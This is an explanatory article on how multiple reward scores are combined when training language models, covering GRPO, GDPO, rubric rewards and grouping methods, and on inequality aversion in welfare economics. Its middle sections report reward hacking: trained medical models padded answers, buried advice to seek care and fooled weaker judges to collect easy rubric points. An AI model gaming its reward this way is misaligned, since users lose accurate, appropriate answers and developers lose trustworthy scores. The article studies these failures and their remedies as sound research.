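# Inequality Aversion Across Reward Components and the Risk of Rewarding Mediocrity

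## What does it mean to train a model on several rewards at once?

In language model training, inequality aversion is a property of the formula that combines several scores for one response into a single reward. If two responses have the same average score, an inequality-averse formula gives the higher reward to the one whose scores are closer together. Developers use such formulas to prevent compensation, where success on one quality makes up for failure on another. However, scores can move closer together because the weak ones rise or because the strong ones fall, and a badly chosen formula rewards both. Philosophers call the second case levelling down, and welfare economists have long studied the same problem with incomes.

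These formulas are used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own output. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a program, a person or another model scores it. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The update uses only the score, so anything the scorer knew about why a response was good or bad can affect the model only through that number.

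### Where the scores come from

Some scores come from rule checks, in which a program runs the model's code or compares its final answer with a known solution. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works best in mathematics and coding. One task can have many checks. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) scored Python programs on seven criteria: format, valid syntax, compilation, running without errors, passing every test, structural similarity to a reference solution, and speed. The weights ran from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing every test.

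When no program can check an answer, a second network, called a reward model, can score it instead. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train the reward model to predict those choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Rubrics are a newer source. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge, itself a language model, marks which of them a response meets. As Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, explain, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where an answer is not simply right or wrong. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One of their methods computes the reward as a weighted share of the criteria met:

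$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. With a rubric of one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.5, the same as a response that meets only the other two.

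Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the judge is given the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, but the trade-offs between criteria are then implicit in the judge's rating, so nobody can inspect them directly.

A reward component is any one of the separate scores given to the same response, whatever its source. Training runs often mix sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, weights a rubric score at 0.5, format and citation quality at 0.2 each, and the use of search tools at 0.1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, offers some reason to mix sources. It describes work in which verifiable and rubric rewards together outperformed either alone.

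Training still has to combine the reward components into one number, because the update scales the change in each response's probability by a single figure. If one response is more accurate and another is better formatted, the components alone don't determine which the model should write more often. The formula that combines them is the aggregator, and choosing one sets an exchange rate between qualities, even if no one states it.

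### GRPO: add first, then normalize

Much of the recent work on this problem starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score on each prompt. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several responses sampled for the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to one question.

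For one prompt, the procedure runs as follows. The model writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 4 to 16 in most of the multi-reward experiments). Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Group normalization computes a response's advantage by rescaling its reward $r_i$ against the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. Training then makes every token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward has several components, $r_i$ is usually the sum of the response's component scores, so the scores are added before they are normalized.

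Adding raw scores causes trouble when the components have different scales. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools with two components: a format score of 0 or 1, and a correctness score running from −3 to 3. Take four invented responses on those scales. Response A is fully correct in the wrong format, D is entirely wrong in the right format, and B and C lie between them. (The standard deviations here divide by four, the number of responses.)

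| Response | Correctness | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.34 | −1.00 | 0.17 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.73 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −0.72 |
| D | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.21 | −1.34 | 1.00 | −0.17 |

Under GRPO the order is A, B, C, D, the same as it would be without the format score. Format can change a total by at most 1, while neighbouring correctness scores here differ by 2. Format counts for so little because of the scales used for the scores, though no one chose that weighting deliberately.

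The same imbalance appears in the denominator. Hu and colleagues note that the variance of a summed reward equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its components. In the table, the variances are 5 for correctness and 0.25 for format, and the covariance of −0.5 counts twice, so the total is 4.25. In their own example, with four responses and three rewards, the reward with the widest scale supplies about 91% of the total. To correct this, they replace the covariances in the denominator with correlations and leave the summed reward in the numerator unchanged. This changes the size of the update the group produces, but it cannot change the order of the responses within the group because they all share the same denominator, so A would still rank above B.

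### GDPO: normalize first, then average

Liu and colleagues proposed the other order in GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which normalizes each component separately within the group and then adds the normalized scores. Finally, it rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts so that their size does not grow with the number of components. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) write the middle step as an average instead of a sum. With a fixed number of components, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the batch rescaling removes.

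In the last column of the table, B, which is mostly right and in the right format, overtakes A. D also overtakes C, which may be undesirable because an entirely wrong answer in the right format now scores higher than a less wrong answer in the wrong format. Separate normalization makes one standard deviation of format worth one standard deviation of correctness, so a developer who wants a different balance has to add weights after normalizing. Montero and colleagues note that multiplying a component by a positive constant beforehand has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the constant.

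GDPO also keeps some distinctions that GRPO erases. Imagine two responses and two pass-or-fail components. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both, GRPO assigns the same pair, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. (These figures, from Liu and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses.)

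Training with GDPO gave modestly better results than training with GRPO. On a public test of tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, produced the correct format 76.3% of the time after GRPO and 80.7% after GDPO, and its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed, a change other developers had tried for different reasons, the model never learned the format.

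A normalized score measures how a response compares with the others in its group, not how good it is, and this affects every method that uses the score. If fifteen of sixteen responses pass a format check, each pass scores 0.26 and the one failure scores −3.87. If only half pass, each pass scores 1 and each failure −1, so the same failure is penalized nearly four times as heavily when every other response passes.

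GRPO and GDPO both add scores across reward components, and a sum doesn't reflect how evenly those scores are spread. A response with normalized scores of 2 and −2 gets the same total as one with 0 and 0. An inequality-averse aggregator distinguishes the two, often by using a variance, a term that has at least three meanings in this literature.

### Three different variances

The variance that matters for inequality aversion runs across the components of one response. For a response with normalized scores $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and average $\bar z$, it is

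$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(z_j-\bar z)^2$$

Montero and colleagues base a penalty on component variance, which they state is measured across objectives, not across sampled responses. In the table, A and D have a component variance of 1.37, and B and C have one of 0.08. Only the average distinguishes B, which is evenly good, from C, which is evenly bad.

Variance across reward components is different from variance in total reward across the responses to one prompt, which training depends on. If all the responses in a group earn the same total, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a more general result for RLHF. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in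 variance raises the lower bound tenfold. This holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, but gives the likely ones nearly equal scores, can make training slower than a much less accurate one that spreads those scores out. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. A developer who applied the advice to "penalize variance" to these totals would remove the signal that the model learns from.

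The remaining kind of variance is between reward models that score the same quality of the same response, where a wide spread is a sign of uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one factual answer about who created Superman varied widely. Their method keeps the trained model closer to the starting policy on responses whose scores are uncertain. In a toy problem with three options and noisy scores, training that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for training that accounted for it.

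Other methods subtract the uncertainty from the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general rule for doing so. They treat the true reward $r$ as unknown, with a probability distribution $p$ that expresses what the reward models jointly suggest. They then imagine an adversary who may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution, at a price that rises with the distance between the two. The parameter $\beta$ sets the price. The worst the adversary can do is the pessimistic effective reward:

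$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change nothing, and the formula returns the mean of the reward models' scores. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it returns the lowest score. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ exactly. Coste and colleagues had earlier proposed all three rules (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) as separate heuristics for combining reward models.

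The mean-minus-variance version is safe only near the conditions that justify it. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. With $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the variance version gives 0.72. With $\beta = 0.05$, the exact formula gives 0.08, but the variance version gives −0.8, which is below all ten scores. Hahami and colleagues observe that no distribution over the ensemble's actual scores could justify such a value.

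If we replace the reward models with reward components and write $k$ for $1/\beta$, the same expression becomes SoftMin, which Montero and colleagues use to combine the components of a single response. The algebra is the same, but differences between scores now have another meaning. Ten reward models that disagree about one quality cannot all be right, so the low scores are evidence that the high ones are mistaken, and it makes sense to be cautious. But an accuracy score of 0.9 and a format score of 0.2 can both be right. Better reward models would shrink the disagreement in the ensemble but not the gap between accuracy and format. The argument from uncertainty therefore does not justify penalizing uneven components, which needs a separate reason.

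Disagreement between judges should also be handled differently from disagreement between reward components. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two judge models score each response against the same rubric. When the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced the response's reward with the group's mean, which set its advantage to zero, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged that response. This removed about 5% of responses and raised the trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best result with a single judge. The rule is reasonable for two opinions about the same thing. Applied to components, it would discard every response that is strong on one quality and weak on another, and a model could learn from those responses how the two qualities trade off.

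In practice, the two kinds of spread can be mixed. When a judge model scores every criterion of a rubric, a low component score may reflect a weakness in the response or a scoring error by the judge, so the variance across components includes both differences in quality and judging errors.

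## Why would anyone penalize uneven scores?

The usual reason is that a weighted sum lets a response that fails on one component make up the lost reward on others. Montero and colleagues call the result "constraint neglect". This compensation is often harmless. For example, an essay with a dull opening and a strong argument may deserve the same mark as one with a lively opening and a weaker argument. Compensation is a problem when the failed component is essential to the response.

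Many rubrics contain components like that. Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But in their weighted sum, a response can make up for the omission by meeting lesser criteria, as the earlier example showed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums, and its method sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails any essential criterion.

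*FACES* (2026), a method for training models on emotional-support conversations, gives some idea of how often compensation distorts a ranking. A response counted as a critical failure if its strategy or outcome score fell in the bottom quarter of all candidates. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter of responses when ranked by a weighted sum, and none of the top quarter when ranked with a geometric mean or a gate. But GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and the problem was more common within those groups. The sum gave its highest advantage to a critical failure in 14.9% of 369 prompt groups. Gating only reduced this to 11.1%, perhaps because some response must rank highest even when the whole group is bad.

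### A fixed price for every criterion

Compensation matters more in training than in ranking, because a model can learn to seek it out. Suppose a rubric has only positive weights $w_i$, and the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected reward under a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by one percentage point always adds the same amount to the reward, however hard the criterion is and however bad the rest of the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example in which deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more than a reminder to drink fluids. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have, while any model can add the reminder. If both earn the same, a model can raise its reward most easily by adding more reminders.

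This argument doesn't prove that training will produce what the reward favours, so the researchers trained models to find out. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO and a rubric dataset whose medical questions typically had 20 to 30 criteria each. Training ran for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. One judge model, Doubao-mini, supplied the rewards, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the results.

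They graded the medical models in two ways, both using HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind the models trained on. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on and that training never used. These test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone should go to hospital. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, not doctors, but on an earlier set that doctors had labelled, it matched their labels nearly as well as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard agreement score).

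Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The average answer grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one test user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long answer.

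The researchers also showed two judges pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94% of the time. But the judges contradicted each other almost completely on science, and both nearly always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

### Conjunctive grouping and failure clauses

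The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, and gives credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it. Write $q_i = 1$ if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i|$$

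The product is 1 only if every $q_i$ in the group is 1. Let $s_k$ be group $k$'s share of the total weight. If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the value $V_i$ of improving on criterion $i$ (the rate at which the expected reward rises with $p_i$) is that share times the probability that the rest of the group holds:

$$V_i = s_k \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j \qquad (j \text{ in group } k)$$

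Suppose a rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, four of which form a group. Under a plain sum, each criterion is worth 0.05. In the group, a criterion's value falls by half to 0.025 if the model meets each of the other three half the time, and nearly triples to 0.146 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore gives the model more reward for supplying the last missing piece of a good answer than for picking up an isolated easy point.

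Grouping can act only on what the criteria mention, so a response loses no credit for a needless scan or a buried decision if no criterion forbids it. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. For one question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a language model sorted 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. In practice, the judge reads the whole description and returns one verdict per group, so separate verdicts are never multiplied.

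Before any training, the researchers checked these incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
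| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A harmless paraphrase changes every reward by about one point, so only larger changes mean much. Under the sum, adding a name to the answer raises the reward a lot, while deleting the most important advice barely lowers it. Grouping removes the gain from adding the name, but it doesn't increase the penalty for deleting the advice. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the reward doesn't fall further when an answer breaks another criterion in a group that already fails.

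After training, ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, better than the weighted sum on both. It was still 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attributed the remaining loss to adding the groups together, which means extra material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters. With Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

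### How much of the damage comes from the sum?

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. These are the main medical results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs per reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted up | 25.3 | 32.0 |
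| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus one criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length, so this control doesn't fully rule out length as an explanation. In a fairer comparison, both trained models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, and ProRubric won 83% of the decided medical pairs.

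A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from its starting point. At the strongest setting, it preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning much. A weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, is more informative. At that setting, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and ProRubric scored 48.0, with higher coverage as well. This was the widest gap between the two rewards across the four KL settings tested, including no penalty, and it is good evidence that the aggregator matters.

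Using GPT-5.6-luna as the judge changed the size of the effect but not its direction. It scored the untrained model at 33.7, the weighted sum at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3 and the word-for-word grouping at 22.4. The training data were not harmful in themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring responses released with the rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. That beats every aggregator in the table, though the fine-tuned model lost accuracy on a medical exam.

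Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same reversal earlier and explained it differently. When they compared a trained medical model with its starting point, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Completeness improved, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. They attributed this to what the rubrics left out. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it could be misleading or bloated.

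The table supports both explanations about equally. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and adding one missing criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2. ProRubric's version, which does both, still left the model 11 points short. In science, regrouping the criteria with their original wording recovered little, and most of the recovery came from the rewritten descriptions.

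### Grouping is not a variance penalty

None of these experiments tested a variance penalty, which works differently from grouping. Grouping requires a judgement about which criteria belong together, while a variance penalty depends only on how far apart the scores are. Under the grouped reward, meeting one more criterion can never lower the total, because a product of zeros and ones cannot fall when one of them rises. With a variance penalty, raising a score that is already high can lower the total, because it also widens the spread.

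They also direct effort differently. Within a group, the weakest criterion matters most. If the model meets one criterion 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, a small gain on the weaker one is worth three times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. Between groups, training favors whichever group is nearly complete and puts little effort into a group that fails on many criteria. A penalty on variance across all components doesn't use groups, so it applies wherever a score is far from the average.

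The improvement may not have come from all-or-nothing credit. Giving ProRubric's groups of criteria partial credit produced a score of 36.3 on appropriateness, about the same as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers do not claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. Putting every criterion into one group gave 36.9, but in about two thirds of the sampled sets, every response then received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from those sets.

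### When qualities are only useful together

Whether compensation is a fault depends on the task, and there are several distinct reasons to want balance. The most direct is that some qualities are worthless alone. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, treated the goal as a logical AND: a response should be helpful and harmless. They called a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference response, and took the probability $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ from a reward model, where $\sigma$ converts a score difference into a probability. If the judgements are independent, the probability of being good on everything is the product, and its logarithm is a sum:

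$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two qualities, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. On the reward models' own scale, both pairs add up to about 4.4, so a plain sum scores the responses equally. The chances of being good on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45, and the transformed reward favours the even response by a factor of 1.8. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum produced more balanced models, and more of their responses beat the starting model's median on both qualities.

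One criterion can depend on another without the reverse being true. Citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, but correct facts are useful without citations. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped these dependencies and reduced the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite probably failed. If a strong prerequisite has a 20% chance of being met, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.32. On a HealthBench subset, this method scored 62.9, against 56.7 for a plain sum and 54.6 for a hard gate, which removed the credit entirely. Lv and colleagues argue that with a hard gate, one wrong verdict from a judge can remove credit the response deserved.

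A gate can also fail by covering too little of the reward. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes one that capped the score of a reasoning step if its logic or factual accuracy was poor. The cap had no measurable effect on training. The step scores, which averaged at most 1, were then added to an outcome score with a weight of 3, so a good outcome could still easily make up for poor reasoning.

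This reason for balance does not apply when each part is useful by itself. In a literature survey, one more relevant method helps the reader even if another is missing. On ResearchQA, a test of such questions, the plain sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1. The reason also does not apply when the goal is one outstanding quality. Someone who asks for twenty slogans will keep one, and would rather have one brilliant slogan and nineteen failures than twenty competent ones.

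### When more of a good thing adds little

Balance also makes sense if improvements matter less as a score rises. Wang and colleagues compare two responses, one that people prefer to the reference 99% of the time and another they prefer 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, readers will hardly notice the difference. Training on the raw reward can still increase the better response's probability relative to the other by a factor of ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01, because the transformation is steep below the reference and flattens above it. Training then focuses more on weak scores without penalizing strong ones.

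The curve has to flatten in the right place. Wang and colleagues set a separate helpfulness reference for each prompt, at a score that about 15% of the starting model's responses exceeded. Using one fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than using no transformation.

In some tasks, the last improvement can be worth more than all the earlier ones. A program that passes nine of ten tests may be useless, and a proof with one gap doesn't establish its theorem. A researcher looking for a counterexample would gladly accept unclear prose if the counterexample were correct. In these cases, moving effort from the strongest component to the weakest can lose most of the value.

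### When a very high score is suspicious

A developer may also distrust any single score that climbs very high, because the model may have found a way to fool the scorer. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge newly credited early in training and 65% later. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Wang and colleagues saw similar tricks in models trained on raw rewards, such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a professional. Their transformed reward reduced both.

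Distrust of a high score is a reason to limit the reward for it. It is a weaker reason to compare that score with the others, since a model that fools the judge equally on every criterion will have even scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses the same problem without measuring evenness, by scoring a random subset of the criteria during training so that the model cannot rely on a fixed list.

Caution can also suppress unusual answers that are good. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that penalizing uncertain rewards curbed exploitation, but suggests it may also have discouraged exploration of unfamiliar high-quality outputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) goes further by training against the worst reward function that still correlates with the known one. That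 worst case can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour the starting model never shows.

There is little reason to distrust a high score when a reliable program checks the answer, and sometimes the low score is the faulty one. Montero and colleagues tested the effect of faulty scores by randomly corrupting half the labels of one rubric criterion. An aggregator that uses only the lowest score then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while SoftMin gave it 1.2 times. Both formulas treat a low score the same way whether the answer is weak or the judge is wrong, though in this experiment the corruption caused no detectable loss on HealthBench.

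Even accurate scores can be uneven for reasons unrelated to quality. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge may separate success from failure by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another, so equally weighted criteria contribute unequal gains. Criteria also differ in difficulty, so a uniformly decent response will pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a model from educational testing that estimates each criterion's difficulty and how sharply it separates good responses from bad. The model then treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality. Under this model, passing only the easy criteria is expected of a middling response, so the unevenness needs no penalty.

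## How do economists build a dislike of inequality into an average?

Economists work out what equal amount per person would be as good overall as the actual unequal distribution. They call this amount the equally distributed equivalent. If an economist judges incomes of $10,000 and $40,000 to be as good as $20,000 each, the equivalent is $20,000. The average is $25,000, so the inequality costs $5,000 per person.

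The same calculation works for the component scores of a single response. Take two invented responses with three scores each, all between 0 and 1:

$$X = (1.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.2) \qquad Y = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$$

X averages 0.70 and Y averages 0.50. Y's equivalent stays at 0.50 however strong the dislike of inequality is, because its scores are all equal. X's equivalent starts at 0.70 and can fall as far as 0.20, its lowest score, as the dislike grows. Y ranks above X once X's equivalent drops below 0.50, and the choice of formula and parameter determines when that happens.

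### Transfers from rich to poor

*The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920) presented the basic test for such formulas. It argued that inequality falls when income moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the transfer is no larger than the gap between their incomes. Inequality falls most when the transfer is half the gap, which leaves the two people with equal incomes. Dalton cited the economist Arthur Pigou for the two-person case, and economists now call this the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. It rests on the idea that an extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's.

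Transferring 0.1 from X's strongest score to its weakest gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). The average is still 0.70, but an inequality-averse aggregator has to give the new response a higher reward than X.

Dalton used the principle to sort the statistical measures of his day. The mean absolute deviation fails, because a transfer between two people who are both above the average leaves it unchanged. The standard deviation passes. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, list the variance among the measures that fail, but a line of algebra shows that Dalton was right. If an amount $h$ moves from a score $x_1$ to a lower score $x_2$, the sum of squares falls by

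$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 - (x_1-h)^2 - (x_2+h)^2 = 2h\,(x_1 - x_2 - h)$$

This is positive whenever $h$ is smaller than the gap. The mean does not change, so the variance also falls, from 0.127 to 0.080 in the example.

Dalton noted that the principle applies only when the total and the number of people stay the same. X has a total of 2.1 and Y a total of 1.5, so no series of transfers leads from one to the other, and two people who both accept the principle can rank them differently. The principle also doesn't cover a loss that benefits no one. That case requires monotonicity, a separate condition that the aggregate never rises when one score falls and the others stay the same. A formula can satisfy either condition without the other. The arithmetic mean is monotone but doesn't change when a transfer reduces inequality, while the negative of the variance rises with such a transfer but isn't monotone.

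### Atkinson's index and the power mean

Dalton measured inequality by comparing total welfare under equal incomes with total welfare under the actual ones. The result depended on how he measured welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, for example, his measure is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean, and it changes when all incomes double. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, avoided this by comparing two incomes instead of two amounts of welfare. The equally distributed equivalent is

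$$x_e = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

and the Atkinson index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean:

$$A = 1 - \frac{x_e}{\bar x}$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the degree of inequality aversion. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the equivalent is the arithmetic mean and the index is zero. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula would divide by zero, so the equivalent is defined as the formula's limit, the geometric mean. As $\varepsilon$ grows without bound, the equivalent approaches the lowest income.

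Mathematicians call this formula the power mean, with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. More inequality aversion means a lower $p$, so $\varepsilon = 2$ gives $p = -1$, the harmonic mean. X's equivalent is 0.56 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.42 at $\varepsilon = 2$, so X beats Y on the geometric mean but loses on the harmonic mean. The two responses tie at an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.4.

The value of $\varepsilon$ is hard to judge intuitively, so economists translate it into choices. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2025) describes the usual translation, in which $\varepsilon = 3$ means that it is worth taking $8 from one person to give $1 to someone with half the income, because $2^3 = 8$. Surveys that pose such choices have found average values of 2.9 in a group of students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario.

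Fleurbaey and Zambrano prefer to ask about two people who start with the same income, one of whom could become enormously rich at the other's expense. How much may the other lose before the change makes things worse overall? With $\varepsilon$ at 1 or below, that person may lose everything. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the poorer person must keep at least half of the original income, and with $\varepsilon = 3$, about 70%. Dalton had a related worry about the logarithm, which corresponds to the geometric mean. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough income can always add more welfare. He thought a formula based on $1/x$, which leads to the harmonic mean, was more realistic because welfare then levels off.

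Developers often use the geometric mean to stop a high score on one reward component from compensating for a low score on another. It does make compensation harder, because offsetting a low score takes a larger gain elsewhere than it would under an ordinary average. But if scores have no ceiling, a high enough score on one component can still make up for any positive score on another, however low. On a scale that stops at 1, much of the limit on compensation comes from the ceiling.

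### The index can improve while everyone loses

Atkinson's approach produces two numbers, the index and the equivalent, and only the equivalent is sensible to maximize. Suppose X's best score drops from 1.0 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, which is strict levelling down. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the equivalent falls from 0.565 to 0.545, but the Atkinson index also falls, from 0.193 to 0.182, which counts as an improvement by that measure. The index falls because it depends on the ratio of the equivalent to the mean, and the mean fell more proportionally.

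Conversely, the index can rise when one person gains and nobody loses. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) gives an example in which eight people have incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Increasing the 50 to 60 raises the index if $\varepsilon$ is above about 2.25, because the gain goes to someone well above the poorest. The equivalent rises for every $\varepsilon$, because a power mean of positive numbers always rises when one of them does.

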